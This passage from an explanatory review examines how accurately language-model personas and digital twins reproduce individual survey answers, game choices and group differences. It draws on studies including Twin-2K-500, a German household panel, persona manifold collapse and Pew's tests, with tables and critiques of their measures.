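The correlation of 0.73 for the demographic persona looks high because it compares traits within one person, so knowing the typical profile helps. The demographic persona added little, since its error of 0.65 was no smaller than the error from predicting the average person every time. The combined persona reduced the error to 0.47, about half of the way to the retest. Individual fidelity looks lower when predictions are correlated with scores across people, one trait at a time. By this measure, the interview persona had an average correlation of 0.56, compared with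 0.86 for the retest.

The model could tell which of a person's traits were high or low equally well from survey answers and from interviews, but its error was smaller with survey answers. With interviews, it exaggerated the differences between a person's traits and misjudged the traits' general level. Survey answers may have helped because they showed how each person used a rating scale, even when answers about the trait being predicted were removed.

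Questionnaires record what people say about themselves, so *Identity from the Outside* treats agents like these as evidence about only one aspect of fidelity to a person. The economic games tested choices instead, with up to $10 at stake. In the dictator game, for example, participants received $5 and decided how much to give to a stranger, who had no say.

Richer personas did not reduce the error in the games. The five conditions did not differ reliably, and none was reliably better than predicting the average choice for everyone. The interview and combined personas were slightly better at telling who would be more generous, with an average correlation across people of 0.11, compared with 0.04 for demographics. The participants' own retest had a correlation of 0.44, so the agents missed fairly stable differences between people.

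The two-hour interviews did not help predict how participants would play because they contained little relevant information. No participant had said how they would play, and Claude Opus 5.5 found grounds for an inference in only 5.5% of cases. Park and colleagues suggest that people may describe their values sincerely without revealing how they act when money or reputation is at stake. Emotion can also affect such decisions, but none of the personas described the participant's mood on the day.

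### The eight distortions

Agents can predict individuals fairly well and still misrepresent the population. Park and colleagues therefore measured how far richer personas reduced eight distortions that earlier studies had found in simulations. The first six concern answers to the General Social Survey, the seventh concerns the experiments, and the eighth concerns the economic games.

| Distortion | How they measured it | Demographics | Interview and survey | People | Gap closed |
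|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased averages | Average shift in the mean answer, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 50% |
| Too little variety | Spread of answers relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 | 57% |
| Wrong distribution | Average number of steps along the answer scale that answers would have to move to match people's | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 49% |
| Answers too closely linked | Average correlation between pairs of questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 60% |
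| Attitudes collapsing onto one dimension | Share of the variation that a single underlying dimension explains | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 64% |
| Ideological sorting | Average correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 60% |
| Exaggerated experimental effects | Median ratio of simulated to human effects | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 | 46% |
| Hyper-rationality | Excess of money-maximising behaviour in the games | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 | −4% |

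The last column gives the improvement as a share of the original gap. For the spread of answers, that is (0.87 − 0.70) ÷ (1 − 0.70), or 57%. The median of the eight percentages is 53.5%.

Several of these distortions are part of the same caricature. Suppose Joan is conservative but supports legal abortion and distrusts the police. A model given only her age, race, gender, ideology and party will tend to answer every question on her behalf with the standard conservative view. If it does this for everyone, the simulated conservatives will all resemble one another, attitudes will match ideology far too closely, and one answer will predict the rest. An interview can correct this because Joan can say where she disagrees with other conservatives.

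Some loss of variety is normal in any method that gives its best guess for each person. Decision trees trained on the survey produced 85% of the human spread, almost the same as the combined persona's 87%. But the trees' answers were less closely linked than the combined persona's, so part of that distortion seems to come from the language model.

The median also depends on the model. With GPT-4o, demographic personas gave 94% of the human spread and the combined persona gave 91%, so more information did not increase variety. A low distortion score also does not necessarily mean the simulation is good. Attitudes were less closely linked under the self-written paragraphs than under the combined persona, but only because the predictions were so noisy, and the paragraphs were the least accurate of the five personas.

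The exaggerated effects would matter most to someone planning an experiment. One of the five experiments tested whether people with more power in a business relationship are less trusting. Based on the human results, a researcher would need 145 people per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. A researcher who relied on the combined persona instead would recruit only eight per condition and very probably miss the effect. The combined persona got the relative size of the effects roughly right, with a correlation of 0.92 across the experiments, but because there were only five, the true correlation could be as low as 0.22. The 2024 agents' correlation was first reported as 0.98, but Park and colleagues later found an error in their code and corrected it to 0.68.

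A model fine-tuned on interviews and surveys closed a median of 69.3% of the gap, and at the median it no longer exaggerated effects. But it had been trained on other participants' responses in the same five experiments, so the result is little evidence of how it would perform on new ones. Fine-tuning on demographics alone closed only 28%.

### Why hyper-rationality did not move

Hyper-rationality means acting more like an earnings maximiser than people do. For each game, Park and colleagues identified the choice that would have earned the most money, given how the other participants played. They then measured how much further the agents went in that direction than people did, counting a game as zero if the agents deviated the other way, and averaged over the five games. The benchmark for people is 0.013 rather than zero because their choices shifted slightly between the two rounds.

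Most of the agents' score of 0.043 comes from one game, the public goods game. Each of four players has $4 and can pay into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. A player gets back only 50 cents of each dollar paid in, so a player earns the most by keeping everything. People contributed 74% of their money on average, and agents with the combined persona contributed 56%. That difference of 0.18, divided by five games, adds 0.036 to the score.

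In other games the agents were not especially rational. In the trust game, the experimenter triples whatever the first player sends, and the second player decides how much to return. Second players returned 47% on average, so sending everything would have earned the most. People sent 68%, while agents with the combined persona sent 52%. In the prisoner's dilemma, where betraying the other player always pays better, 64% of people and 70% of these agents cooperated.

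A better explanation is that the model has default choices. With no persona, Claude Opus 5.5 sent half its money in the trust game, contributed half in the public goods game and always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. The first two choices stayed close to half under all five personas. Cooperation stayed at 98% with the demographic persona, but the richer personas brought it much closer to the human rate. The hyper-rationality score does not count this improvement because the original error was too much cooperation. On a measure that counts errors in both directions, the combined persona closed 42% of the gap, almost all of it in the prisoner's dilemma.

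Fine-tuning on interviews and surveys replaced the model's default behaviour with a different default. The model now sent 90% of its money in the trust game and contributed 90% in the public goods game, well above the human averages. Although it was now too generous, its hyper-rationality score was almost unchanged at 0.044, because sending more is the profitable choice in the trust game. The whole score comes from the 0.22 by which it exceeded the human average in that game, divided by five. Its average error in the games fell to 0.24, but it did so because the model gave nearly everyone the same answer. Park and colleagues suggest combining what people say about themselves with records of what they do, such as their everyday computer use.

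## Digital twins built from hundreds of survey answers

In the interview study, a list of a person's survey answers predicted their other survey answers about as well as the transcript of a two-hour interview did. Twin-2K-500 contains such lists for 2,058 Americans. The dataset is public, so several teams have tested twins of the same people.

Toubia and his co-authors recruited the participants on Prolific in early 2025. Of the 500 questions, 279 come from personality tests, 85 test knowledge and reasoning, 34 measure economic preferences such as patience, and 14 are demographic. Another 48 come from classic experiments on biased judgement, and the last 40 ask whether the person would buy a product at a given price. The fourth round repeated the 88 questions on biases and prices to provide a benchmark for how consistently people answer the same questions.

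For the first test, the researchers held back those 88 questions and gave GPT-4.1-mini each person's other answers. They scored each prediction by how close it came to the person's answer, so a twin that chose 6 on a seven-point scale when the person chose 5 was off by one of six possible steps and scored 83%. The twins averaged 71.7%, compared with 59.2% for random guessing and 81.7% for the participants themselves when they were retested. Eleven variations in model, format and prompt scored between 67.9% and 71.9%.

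Dividing 71.7 by 81.7 gives a normalised accuracy of 88%. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the test, the twins scored 72.7%, but predicting that everyone would give the average human answer to each question scored 75.6%.

### Nineteen new studies

Classic experiments are also a poor test because descriptions of them may be in a model's training data. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, therefore invited the same people back for 19 preregistered studies, many with new material. The studies covered topics such as hiring algorithms, misinformation, privacy and luxury goods, and 1,784 people took part in at least one. GPT-4.1 then played each person's twin and answered the same questions, using all of that person's answers from Twin-2K-500.

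The researchers compared this full persona with the 14 demographic facts alone and with an empty persona that had no information about the person. The table gives averages over the 164 outcomes they measured. They calculated the correlations across people, separately for each outcome.

| Persona | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 62.9% | 0.001 |
| Empty | 73.4% | 0.080 |
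| Demographic | 74.6% | 0.145 |
| Full | 74.8% | 0.197 |

The full persona was no more accurate than the demographic one, since the 0.2-point difference could easily be chance. It ranked people better, but a correlation of 0.197 is still weak. Peng and colleagues compare this correlation to the one between height and intelligence.

The empty persona gave the model no information about individual participants, but its correlation was still 0.080. This may be because participants in the same study sometimes saw different versions of a question. If both the people and the model gave higher answers to one version, their answers would correlate. Some of the full persona's correlation may come from the same effect.

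A full persona can improve how twins rank people without making their answers more accurate. In a hypothetical example from Peng and colleagues, Joan rates her lack of control over her life at 2 out of 7, and a neighbour with similar demographics rates hers at 4. With demographic personas, both twins might answer 3. With full personas, they might answer 3 and 5. Each prediction is still one point off, but the twins now correctly show that the neighbour feels less in control. On a real question about lack of control, the full persona raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy only from 89.2% to 90.7%.

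The twins did not predict average answers especially well either. Their mean answer to a question differed from the human mean by about a third of a standard deviation, roughly the error a researcher would expect from asking only ten people.

Other configurations hardly helped. The best one set GPT-4.1's temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness from its word choice, and raised the average correlation to 0.232. GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro did no better. A summary a tenth as long as the full persona performed about as well, so the length of the prompt probably didn't limit the twins' performance. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results can't show how the models of late 2026 would do.

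### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues then searched the data for systematic errors and identified five. They had not preregistered specific predictions about them, so these findings are exploratory.

The first problem, which they call insufficient individuation, is that the twins were too much alike. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. With answers converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the full-persona twins' answers differed from their human counterparts' by 0.252 on average, but from the empty-persona answers by only 0.175.

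Stereotyping means relying too heavily on demographics. The answers from full personas differed from those based on demographics alone by only 0.132, even though the full persona contained hundreds of other facts. These distances are weaker evidence than they look, because people's answers are noisy and two sensible predictions of an answer will often be closer to each other than to the answer itself. The two personas were equally accurate, which is better evidence that the model made little use of the additional facts.

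The twins showed representation bias, meaning that they were more accurate for some groups than for others. They did better for people with more education and higher incomes, and for people whose politics and religious attendance were moderate. They may have done better for moderates partly because twins that stay close to the average answer will also be close to people with average views.

The twins also had ideological biases. Their answers showed more trust in other people, more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare and more support for regulating fees than those of their human counterparts. They showed more acceptance of hiring algorithms and rated online targeting as less intrusive. Toubia's team had already noticed a political gap in the first test, where about 45% of people supported more deportations but 74% of twins opposed them.

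The fifth distortion is hyper-rationality, a term Peng and colleagues use for twins that know too much or reason too well. The interview study used it more narrowly, for maximising money in games. In the first test, almost 99% of twins knew that the United Nations has 54 African members, so a misleading number shown beforehand could not influence their estimates as it influenced people's. Another question described a vaccine that had a 5% risk of death but prevented a flu with a 10% risk. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, compared with 4% of twins.

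Twins may also reproduce a human bias only because the model learned the published result in training. People tend to keep whichever option is preselected for them. Peng and colleagues found that twins showed this bias strongly in a classic experiment but not in a new one. Success on a famous experiment is therefore weak evidence of how twins would behave in an unfamiliar one.

### Splitting an answer into its parts

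A correlation might be as low as 0.2 either because the twins miss lasting differences between people or because people answer too inconsistently for anyone to predict their answers. Ahn and colleagues split each answer into parts to distinguish these two explanations.

They begin with the item mean, which is the average human answer to a question. The difference between a person's answer and the item mean is that person's deviation. They then split the deviation into a stable signal, which would recur if the person answered again, and noise, which would not. Finally, they split the stable signal in two. The person signal is someone's average stable deviation across all the questions, and the person-by-item signal is what remains for each particular question. Altogether:

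answer = item mean + person signal + person-by-item signal + noise

The table below applies this to Joan and two invented neighbours, Ray and Dolores, who rate their trust from 0 to 10. The four numbers after each equals sign follow the order of the formula.

| | Doctors | Television news | Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joan | 9 = 8 + 1 + 0 + 0 | 4 = 5 + 1 − 1 − 1 | 3 = 2 + 1 + 1 − 1 |
| Ray | 6 = 8 + 0 − 1 − 1 | 6 = 5 + 0 + 1 + 0 | 3 = 2 + 0 + 0 + 1 |
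| Dolores | 9 = 8 − 1 + 1 + 1 | 5 = 5 − 1 + 0 + 1 | 0 = 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 |

The item mean for television news is 5, and Joan answers 4, so her deviation is −1. Suppose she would answer 5 on average if asked many times. Her stable deviation is then 0, and the −1 is noise, perhaps because she had just seen an irritating report. Her stable deviations for doctors and Congress are +1 and +2, so across the three questions she is on average one point more trusting than other people. This is her person signal. Her person-by-item signal for television news is therefore 0 − 1 = −1, which means that she trusts television news one point less than expected from her general level of trust.

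A persona that describes Joan as a trusting woman conveys only her person signal. A model that uses it correctly would predict 6 for television news, which is worse than predicting the item mean of 5. To improve on the mean, the persona would need to include information about Joan's view of television news or a closely related subject.

### How much of each part the twins recover

Researchers can't see these parts directly in a single answer, but they can estimate their sizes from repeated answers. Ahn and colleagues used 49 questions Twin-2K-500 participants answered twice, typically about four weeks apart. They calculated each part's share of the variance in deviations, which is the average squared deviation from the item mean. They also calculated how much of each stable part they could recover from GPT-4.1-mini's predictions and from the person's own earlier answers, which the model had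 not seen.

| Part of the deviation | Share of variance | Recovered from the twin | Recovered from the earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person signal | 6.4% | 32% | 88% |
| Person-by-item signal | 54.8% | 10% | 58% |
| Noise | 38.8% | – | – |

The first two rows add up to 61.2%, so most of the variation around the item mean is stable. Noise therefore cannot be the main reason for the twins' poor performance. Nearly all of the stable variation is specific to particular questions, which is the kind the twins predict worst.

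A person's earlier answer to the same question recovers only 58% of the person-by-item signal because that answer is also noisy. Leaving aside people's general level, about 59% of the variation in a single answer is stable (54.8 ÷ 92.3), so one earlier answer could be expected to recover about that much. The 58% recovery shows that the signal is predictable, but this method can't predict answers to new questions, which have no earlier answer.

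Ahn and colleagues reanalysed the data from the 19 studies to measure the effect of richer personas. For each question, they subtracted the mean human answer from each person's answer and from each prediction, then correlated the two sets of deviations across all people and questions. The square of this correlation is the share of variance in the human deviations that the predictions explain.

With GPT-4.1 at temperature zero, the explained share was only 0.10% for the empty persona. Demographics raised it to 2.19%, and the full persona raised it to 4.44%. So hundreds of answers roughly doubled the share that demographics explained, whereas accuracy had barely changed. The improvement is real, because the explained share never exceeded 0.036% when the researchers randomly reassigned the predictions to other participants 10,000 times. But it is small compared with the 61.2% that would be possible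 if answers in the new studies were as stable as those in Twin-2K-500. (Participants answered the new questions only once, so this remains an assumption.)

Much of the full persona's improvement over the demographic persona came from the person signal. The full persona recovered person signal equal to 1.6% of the variance in deviations, while the demographic persona recovered essentially none. Recovery of the question-specific signal rose only from 3.1% to 4.3% of the variance.

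Ahn and colleagues also compared the twins' accuracy with that of the item mean in four datasets. The item mean was more accurate in all four, by 1.1 to 2.9 points. A researcher with a new question would not have the item means in advance, as with the most common answers in the interview study. But the comparison shows that the twins' accuracy is not evidence that they represent individuals.

### Missing information or failure to use it

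The results suggest that the twins miss the person-by-item signal partly because the persona lacks relevant information and partly because the model doesn't use the relevant information that is there.

It matters how relevant the survey answers are to the question being predicted. On the ten of the 49 repeated questions that asked whether participants supported particular policies, the twins recovered about a quarter of the person-by-item signal. On 29 other questions, mostly about judgements and choices in psychology experiments, they recovered less than 1%. Participants' answers to those questions contained nearly as much stable question-specific signal, and their own earlier answers recovered about half of it.

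Joan's persona includes her party and ideology, which help a lot in predicting whether she supports more deportations. It has far less information about how risky she thinks bicycles are. Similarly, when Ahn and colleagues rescored the GPT-3 predictions that Argyle and colleagues had made from American election surveys, the predictions explained 21% of the variance in ideology and 19% in party identification but only 0.05% in patriotism. However, after adjusting for other features of the questions, Peng and colleagues found lower correlations for political outcomes than for other outcomes in their new studies.

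The records contain usable information that the twins missed. Ahn and colleagues fitted the answers in the personas with a ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps its coefficients small to avoid fitting noise. The regression explained 9.0% of the variance in deviations in the 19-study data and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500, compared with 4.4% and 5.3% for the twins. Like the decision trees in the interview study, it was trained on other people's answers to each target question, so the comparison doesn't show that it would do better than the twins on a new question.

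Even so, 15.4% is only a quarter of the 61.2% that is stable. Peng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with XGBoost, a method based on decision trees. They trained it on the full personas and up to 650 people's answers to each question, yet its average correlation stayed below 0.29. More flexible methods or larger samples might do better, but standard psychological tests are probably weak predictors of many of the things researchers want to ask about.

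In the same experiment, XGBoost needed answers from about 180 people to match the twins' correlation, but only about 75 to match their accuracy. The twins needed none, so they could be of some use for ranking people on a question that nobody has asked yet, as long as the researcher expects the ranking to be weak.

### Fine-tuning gave variety to the wrong people

Training the model on human answers might help if it fails to use information already in the persona. Peng and colleagues tried this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 to reproduce the participants' answers in Twin-2K-500, then testing it on the new studies. The spread of its answers rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, nearly removing one of the five distortions. But Ahn and colleagues found that its recovery of the person-by-item signal fell from 4.3% to 1.7% of the variance in deviations. The typical error in its average answers also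 grew, from 9 to 20 points on a 100-point scale.

Toubia's team also fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini, using 500 personas. The fine-tuned model gave more varied answers, but often assigned them to the wrong people. A researcher who measured only the spread would have seen a clear improvement. On the repeated questions in Twin-2K-500, the model's recovery of the person-by-item signal fell from 5.7% to 0.5% of the variance after fine-tuning.

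A larger attempt used SocSci210, a collection of 210 social science experiments with more than 400,000 participants. Its creators trained a Qwen model called Socrates on 170 of them and held out 40. According to *Synthetic Personalities*, they found that Socrates matched the distribution of answers in unseen experiments about 13% better than GPT-4o. Ahn and colleagues instead scored how well two versions of Socrates predicted individual deviations, and compared them with a model without that training.

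| Model | Variance explained in the 170 training experiments | Variance explained in the 40 held-out experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Socrates, trained to reproduce human answers | 7.57% | 0.73% |
| Socrates, trained to prefer the human answer to an alternative | 3.65% | 1.83% |
| GPT-4o-mini, not fine-tuned | 1.50% | 1.77% |

Fine-tuning clearly helped both versions of Socrates when they had been trained on human answers to the same questions, but not in new experiments. This fits the interview study, where fine-tuning succeeded with a model trained on other participants' answers to the test questions. Fine-tuning of this kind may help researchers complete a survey that many people have already taken, but these results provide little evidence that it teaches a model to apply a persona to new questions.

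Centaur, the model trained on choices in psychology experiments, did not produce better twins either. Peng and colleagues gave it a summary of each participant's traits, and in Ahn and colleagues' analysis its predictions explained 0.20% of the variance in deviations. The Llama model tested alongside it explained 0.18%, while GPT-4.1 explained at least 2.5% with the same kind of summary. Centaur is built on Llama, so weaknesses in that older model may account for much of the gap with GPT-4.1. Peng and colleagues also note that an unfamiliar prompt format may have hurt its predictions. The result is therefore a weak test of whether training on psychology experiments could help a better base model.

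### A German panel with much higher correlations

*Synthetic Personalities* reports far better results. The researchers built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey that began in 1984. They used 949 questions, mostly from the 2023 round. The basic demographic persona contained 38 answers, the full persona added up to 728 more, and the remaining 183 were used as the test.

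The researchers tried three models with public weights, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and gave them each person's answers either as the original questions and replies or as a prose summary. The table shows the configuration with the highest correlation, which used Qwen 3 with reasoning and the original questions and replies.

| Information in the persona | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
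|---|---|---|
| 38 demographic answers | 71.7% | 0.299 |
| 182 further answers | 70.7% | 0.359 |
| 364 further answers | 73.5% | 0.468 |
| 546 further answers | 75.3% | 0.565 |
| All 728 further answers | 76.7% | 0.590 |

The correlation nearly doubled as the persona grew, although the last 182 answers added little. It reached 0.590, three times the 0.197 that Peng and colleagues had found with their full personas. The twins also varied about as much as real people. Across all Qwen 3 configurations, their spread averaged 99% of the human spread, so insufficient individuation is not inevitable.

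*Synthetic Personalities* suggests that the two correlations differ because each answer in the panel reveals more about an individual than an answer in Twin-2K-500. That may be true, but the choice of test questions seems at least as important. The formula cannot explain the difference, because both studies calculated a correlation across people for each question and then averaged the results. Stronger models are also an unlikely explanation, since the panel study used fairly small ones that can run on a single graphics processor.

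The researchers drew the test questions at random from the same pool as the questions in the persona. About two-thirds of the test questions were about migration, housing, employment, or income, taxes and benefits, and only seven (3.8%) were about attitudes, values or personality. Although the researchers had removed near-duplicates, a persona could still contain many answers closely related to the one the model had to predict. For example, if a woman's persona says she is retired, lives alone and rents her flat, a model can infer much about her working hours, household size and mortgage.

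Peng and colleagues set a harder task by asking about new subjects in separate studies, such as whether participants would share a particular article. A list of personality scores may contain no comparable clue to the answer. The interview study found a similar contrast. Participants had stated or implied the answers to most questions about facts and behaviour, but to far fewer questions about attitudes.

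The samples and scoring differ too. The panel includes many migrants and refugees, and some of its questions are about quantities that can vary enormously from person to person. People who differ that much are easier to rank than people who answer 4 and 5 on an attitude scale. The correlations cover only questions with ordered or numerical answers, while accuracy also covers questions with unordered categories, on which a twin scores either 100% or zero. The panel's best accuracy of 78.8%, from Gemma 4, is therefore not directly comparable with the 74.8% in the 19 studies.

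The panel study did test the model with an empty persona. Qwen 3 without reasoning scored 65–66% this way, compared with 76.2% when it had all of a person's answers. The gain of more than ten points is strong evidence that the persona helped. But the researchers did not test the average human answer as a prediction or ask people the same questions twice, so the study can't show how much of the lasting difference between people the twins recovered.

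Its results also show that wording can matter. When given all the information, every model was more accurate with the original replies than with a prose summary, though the replies took almost three times as many tokens. One woman had chosen "Does not apply at all", the lowest of six options, for a statement about becoming annoyed when others take her attention away. The summary said only that she does not react annoyed, which loses the strength of her answer.

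The researchers had expected the questions on which people differ most to be the most useful, but questions chosen at random worked about as well. They conclude that a twin's quality depends on the total volume of answers. A larger volume may help mainly because it makes the persona more likely to contain something relevant to the question.

That would explain why adding text does not always help. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four models people's Facebook posts and asked them to complete a 60-item Big Five questionnaire as those people. Predictions based on the posts did not consistently improve on the models' default answers, and longer selections of posts did not reliably reduce the error. The models did best for people with scores near the middle of each trait, which they could approximate without learning much from the posts.

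## Adding attributes: do simulated groups differ as real groups do?

Someone comparing groups may not need to simulate any one person accurately. A charity might only want to know whether older women respond to an appeal differently from younger men, and errors about individuals can cancel out in the average. To define groups more finely, researchers usually add attributes to the persona, starting with age and gender, then education, temperament and background. They expect each addition to make the simulated people more distinct.

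In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) report that personas in their experiments moved closer together, rather than further apart, as they gained attributes. They call this effect persona manifold collapse. The "manifold" is the region that the personas occupy in the space of numbers a model computes internally.

### Turning a persona into a vector

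The researchers wrote a stock passage for each attribute value and joined the passages together. The simplest female persona begins "I am a woman", says that social expectations have shaped her views, and then describes her stage of life. The passage on being a man differs only in its gendered words. Richer personas add education, then a decision style such as analytical or risk-seeking, then a background such as urban professional.

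A model playing each persona answered 72 open questions about advertising, websites, habits and values. As a model writes, it computes a long list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state, and the last layer's list determines the probabilities for the next token. Bhattacharyya and colleagues averaged the last-layer lists over all of a persona's answers, which gave one vector *v* per persona. The distance between personas *i* and *j* is the ordinary straight-line distance in many dimensions:

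d(i, j) = √[(vᵢ₁ − vⱼ₁)² + (vᵢ₂ − vⱼ₂)² + …]

The table gives the mean of this distance over pairs of personas.

| Model | Age and gender | + education | + decision style | + background | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, base | 4.10 | 3.84 | 3.24 | 3.17 | 23% |
| Qwen3-8B, post-trained | 7.81 | 4.40 | 3.51 | 3.60 | 54% |
| Qwen-72B, base | 9.13 | 7.13 | 6.89 | 5.97 | 35% |
| Qwen-72B, post-trained | 14.38 | 7.55 | 6.33 | 5.90 | 59% |
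| Llama-3.2-90B, base | 8.23 | 7.11 | 6.78 | 5.82 | 29% |
| Llama-3.2-90B, post-trained | 14.19 | 7.89 | 7.17 | 6.43 | 55% |

In the post-trained Qwen-72B, the distance fell from 14.38 to 5.90, and four-fifths of the fall came from adding education alone. (A figure caption in the paper gives the end value as 5.41, but its table and main text agree on 5.90.)

Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that post-training amplifies the collapse, because the distance fell by a larger share in the post-trained models. But the two models in each pair ended up at nearly the same distance. They differed mainly at the start, when personas had only an age and a gender and the distance was larger in the post-trained models. Perhaps post-training made the models react strongly to those two facts, and adding more information weakened the reaction. This would fit the interview study, where demographics alone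 produced caricatures. Distances in different models aren't strictly comparable, though, since training can change the scale of the hidden states.

### What a shorter distance shows

The mean distance can shrink even if every attribute keeps its full effect on the answers. Suppose each answer reflects only one of a persona's attributes. With age and gender alone, half of the answers reflect each attribute, but with five attributes, only a fifth do. The vectors then become more alike for the same reason that averages of five dice vary less than averages of two. If the attributes are independent and equally influential, the distance is proportional to 1/√k for k attributes, so going from two to five reduces it by 37% without any attribute interfering with another. This dilution could explain why the base models' distances fell by 23–35%. The post-trained models' distances fell further, but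 a real model may not give every attribute equal weight.

Averaging answers also hides which subject each answer was about. If Joan is enthusiastic about advertising and wary about money, while Ray is the reverse, their averages may be close although they disagree on both subjects. In Ahn and colleagues' terms, the average keeps something like the person signal but loses much of the person-by-item signal, which accounts for most of the stable differences between real people.

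It is also unclear whether 5.90 is a short distance. Two personas that far apart are easy to distinguish if repeated runs of the same persona differ by 1, but very hard if those runs differ by 10. Bhattacharyya and colleagues reworded the personas and found that the mean distance hardly changed, but the mean doesn't measure how far each persona moved.

They also kept the attributes fixed while varying the length of the description from 12 to about 2,050 tokens. The distance didn't shrink steadily with length, which is good evidence that long prompts alone don't cause the collapse. The same experiment suggests that distance is a poor measure of how well a simulation works. In the larger Qwen model, the mean distance was 9.94 with a 12-token table of attributes and 15.39 with the longest narrative, but in a separate test, personas in each format correctly predicted responses to tweets 58.8%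 of the time.

### Disagreement between groups

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also tested behaviour directly, using human data on political and social questions, moral dilemmas about whose lives to save, and the appeal of websites. They defined groups by up to four attributes, selected pairs of groups that disagreed strongly, and had models answer as members of each group. For each pair, they calculated the distance between the two groups' human answers and the distance between their simulated answers, then correlated the two sets of distances.

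The correlations ranged from −0.37 (GPT-4o on websites) to 0.30 (the base version of Qwen3-8B on political and social questions), and 11 of the 16 were negative. The simulated answers therefore could not be used to predict which groups disagree most.

The researchers interpret this as flattening, where different groups produce similar answers. A correlation can't show that, because it would stay the same if every simulated distance doubled or halved. The negative values suggest instead that the models separated the wrong groups. Selecting only pairs that disagreed strongly also narrowed the range of human distances, which tends to weaken a correlation. Because the published correlations combine groups defined by different numbers of attributes, they don't show that adding attributes made the simulation worse.

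### Detailed customer profiles against age and gender

A further test does compare simple personas with detailed ones. Marketers often describe the people they most want to reach in an "ideal customer profile". The researchers had GPT-5.2 generate such profiles with the help of web searches, then checked them for plausibility. One profile for the computer maker ASUS describes Helena Virtanen, a 24-year-old in Helsinki who plays esports semi-professionally and wants a machine that stays cool. For each brand, a panel of simulated people predicted how much engagement its tweets would get. The researchers averaged the predictions and counted the average as correct if it fell on the right side of a fixed threshold between high and low engagement.

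| Persona | Tweets, average of three industries | Marketing emails |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.88% | 50.00% |
| Age and gender | 61.80% | 70.00% |
| Automatic customer profiles | 52.66% | 58.57% |
| Brand-specific customer profiles | 50.74% | – |

Personas with only an age and a gender clearly did better than the detailed ideal customers, but the two groups differed in more than detail. A panel that varies in age and gender can resemble the general public, whereas the ideal customers are a narrow selection. For example, one ideal customer for the jeweller Bulgari is a 55-year-old gallery owner in Seoul who buys jewellery as heirlooms, and the people who react to Bulgari's tweets may include few like her. A fairer test would start with one cross-section of people and add details to it.

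The wording may also matter. In the experiment on length, accuracy ranged from 53.8% to 63.7% even though the attributes stayed the same. That range is about as large as the gap between the simple personas and the customer profiles. The task also scores a panel on how well it forecasts the public's reaction, so it doesn't test whether the simulated people differ from one another as real people do.

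We can't tell from invented profiles whether real people's data would help. Helena is an invented persona, so her interest in cooling has no connection with anything a particular person did. If Joan explains in an interview why she stopped trusting the school board, the remark comes from the person whose answers the model has to predict. Agents built from interviews with real people were more accurate and more varied than agents built from demographic facts. Persona manifold collapse may well occur when a designer combines stock attributes, but it is weak evidence against personas built from people's own records.

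Bhattacharyya and colleagues also searched for combinations of attributes that improved the match with human answers. Education with gender did well on political and social questions in one model, while political identity with income did badly. The best combinations differed between models and tasks. When many combinations are tried, some will do well by luck, so the best ones need testing on new questions.

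### Pew's twins and its human panel

According to *Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026), the American polling organisation Pew Research Center tested personas by giving a language model each panel member's demographic profile and earlier answers, then having it complete new questionnaires as that person. Pew could compare the model's answers with those from its own panel.

In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), Smith and colleagues report that, despite using real data about each person, the twins estimated public opinion poorly, especially for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The twins also tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal, as the chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* describes.

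The size of such errors depends heavily on the question. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, describes four experiments run by the survey firm Verasight. One system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump, but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, because a larger sample averages out random errors but not a bias that all the simulated people share. Verasight sells surveys of real people and Pew conducts them, so both have some interest in the outcome.

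### How differences can shrink and grow

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found that models exaggerate the differences between groups, which seems to contradict the claim that simulated groups become too similar. The study gave four models only demographic facts, including political views for the American questions. On ten questions from the General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, the gaps between simulated groups were two to four times as large as those between real groups. Political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in a model's answers. A company using these simulations to decide which group to target would have chosen the wrong one in 50–72% of cases.

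Wang, Shan and Ku found that simulated groups were too alike. They used American responses to a 2019 Pew survey on economic inequality and a 2023 international survey module on national identity. The models received eight of each person's earlier answers and, in some conditions, a 15-entry demographic record. Even with the correct record, the models mostly preserved group differences in circumstances, such as savings and debts, but flattened or reversed differences in attitudes towards government and inequality. The errors were worst for groups defined by religion or ethnic origin.

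Part of the contradiction disappears once the gap between groups is separated from the variety within them. Suppose that two equally large groups rate their confidence in banks from 0 to 10. The share of variation that group membership explains is (gap/2)² ÷ [(gap/2)² + spread²], where the spread is the standard deviation within each group. In this invented example, the simulated groups have a smaller gap than the real ones but much less internal variety:

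| | Gap between averages | Spread within each group | Variation explained by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5% |
| Simulation | 0.4 | 0.2 | 50% |

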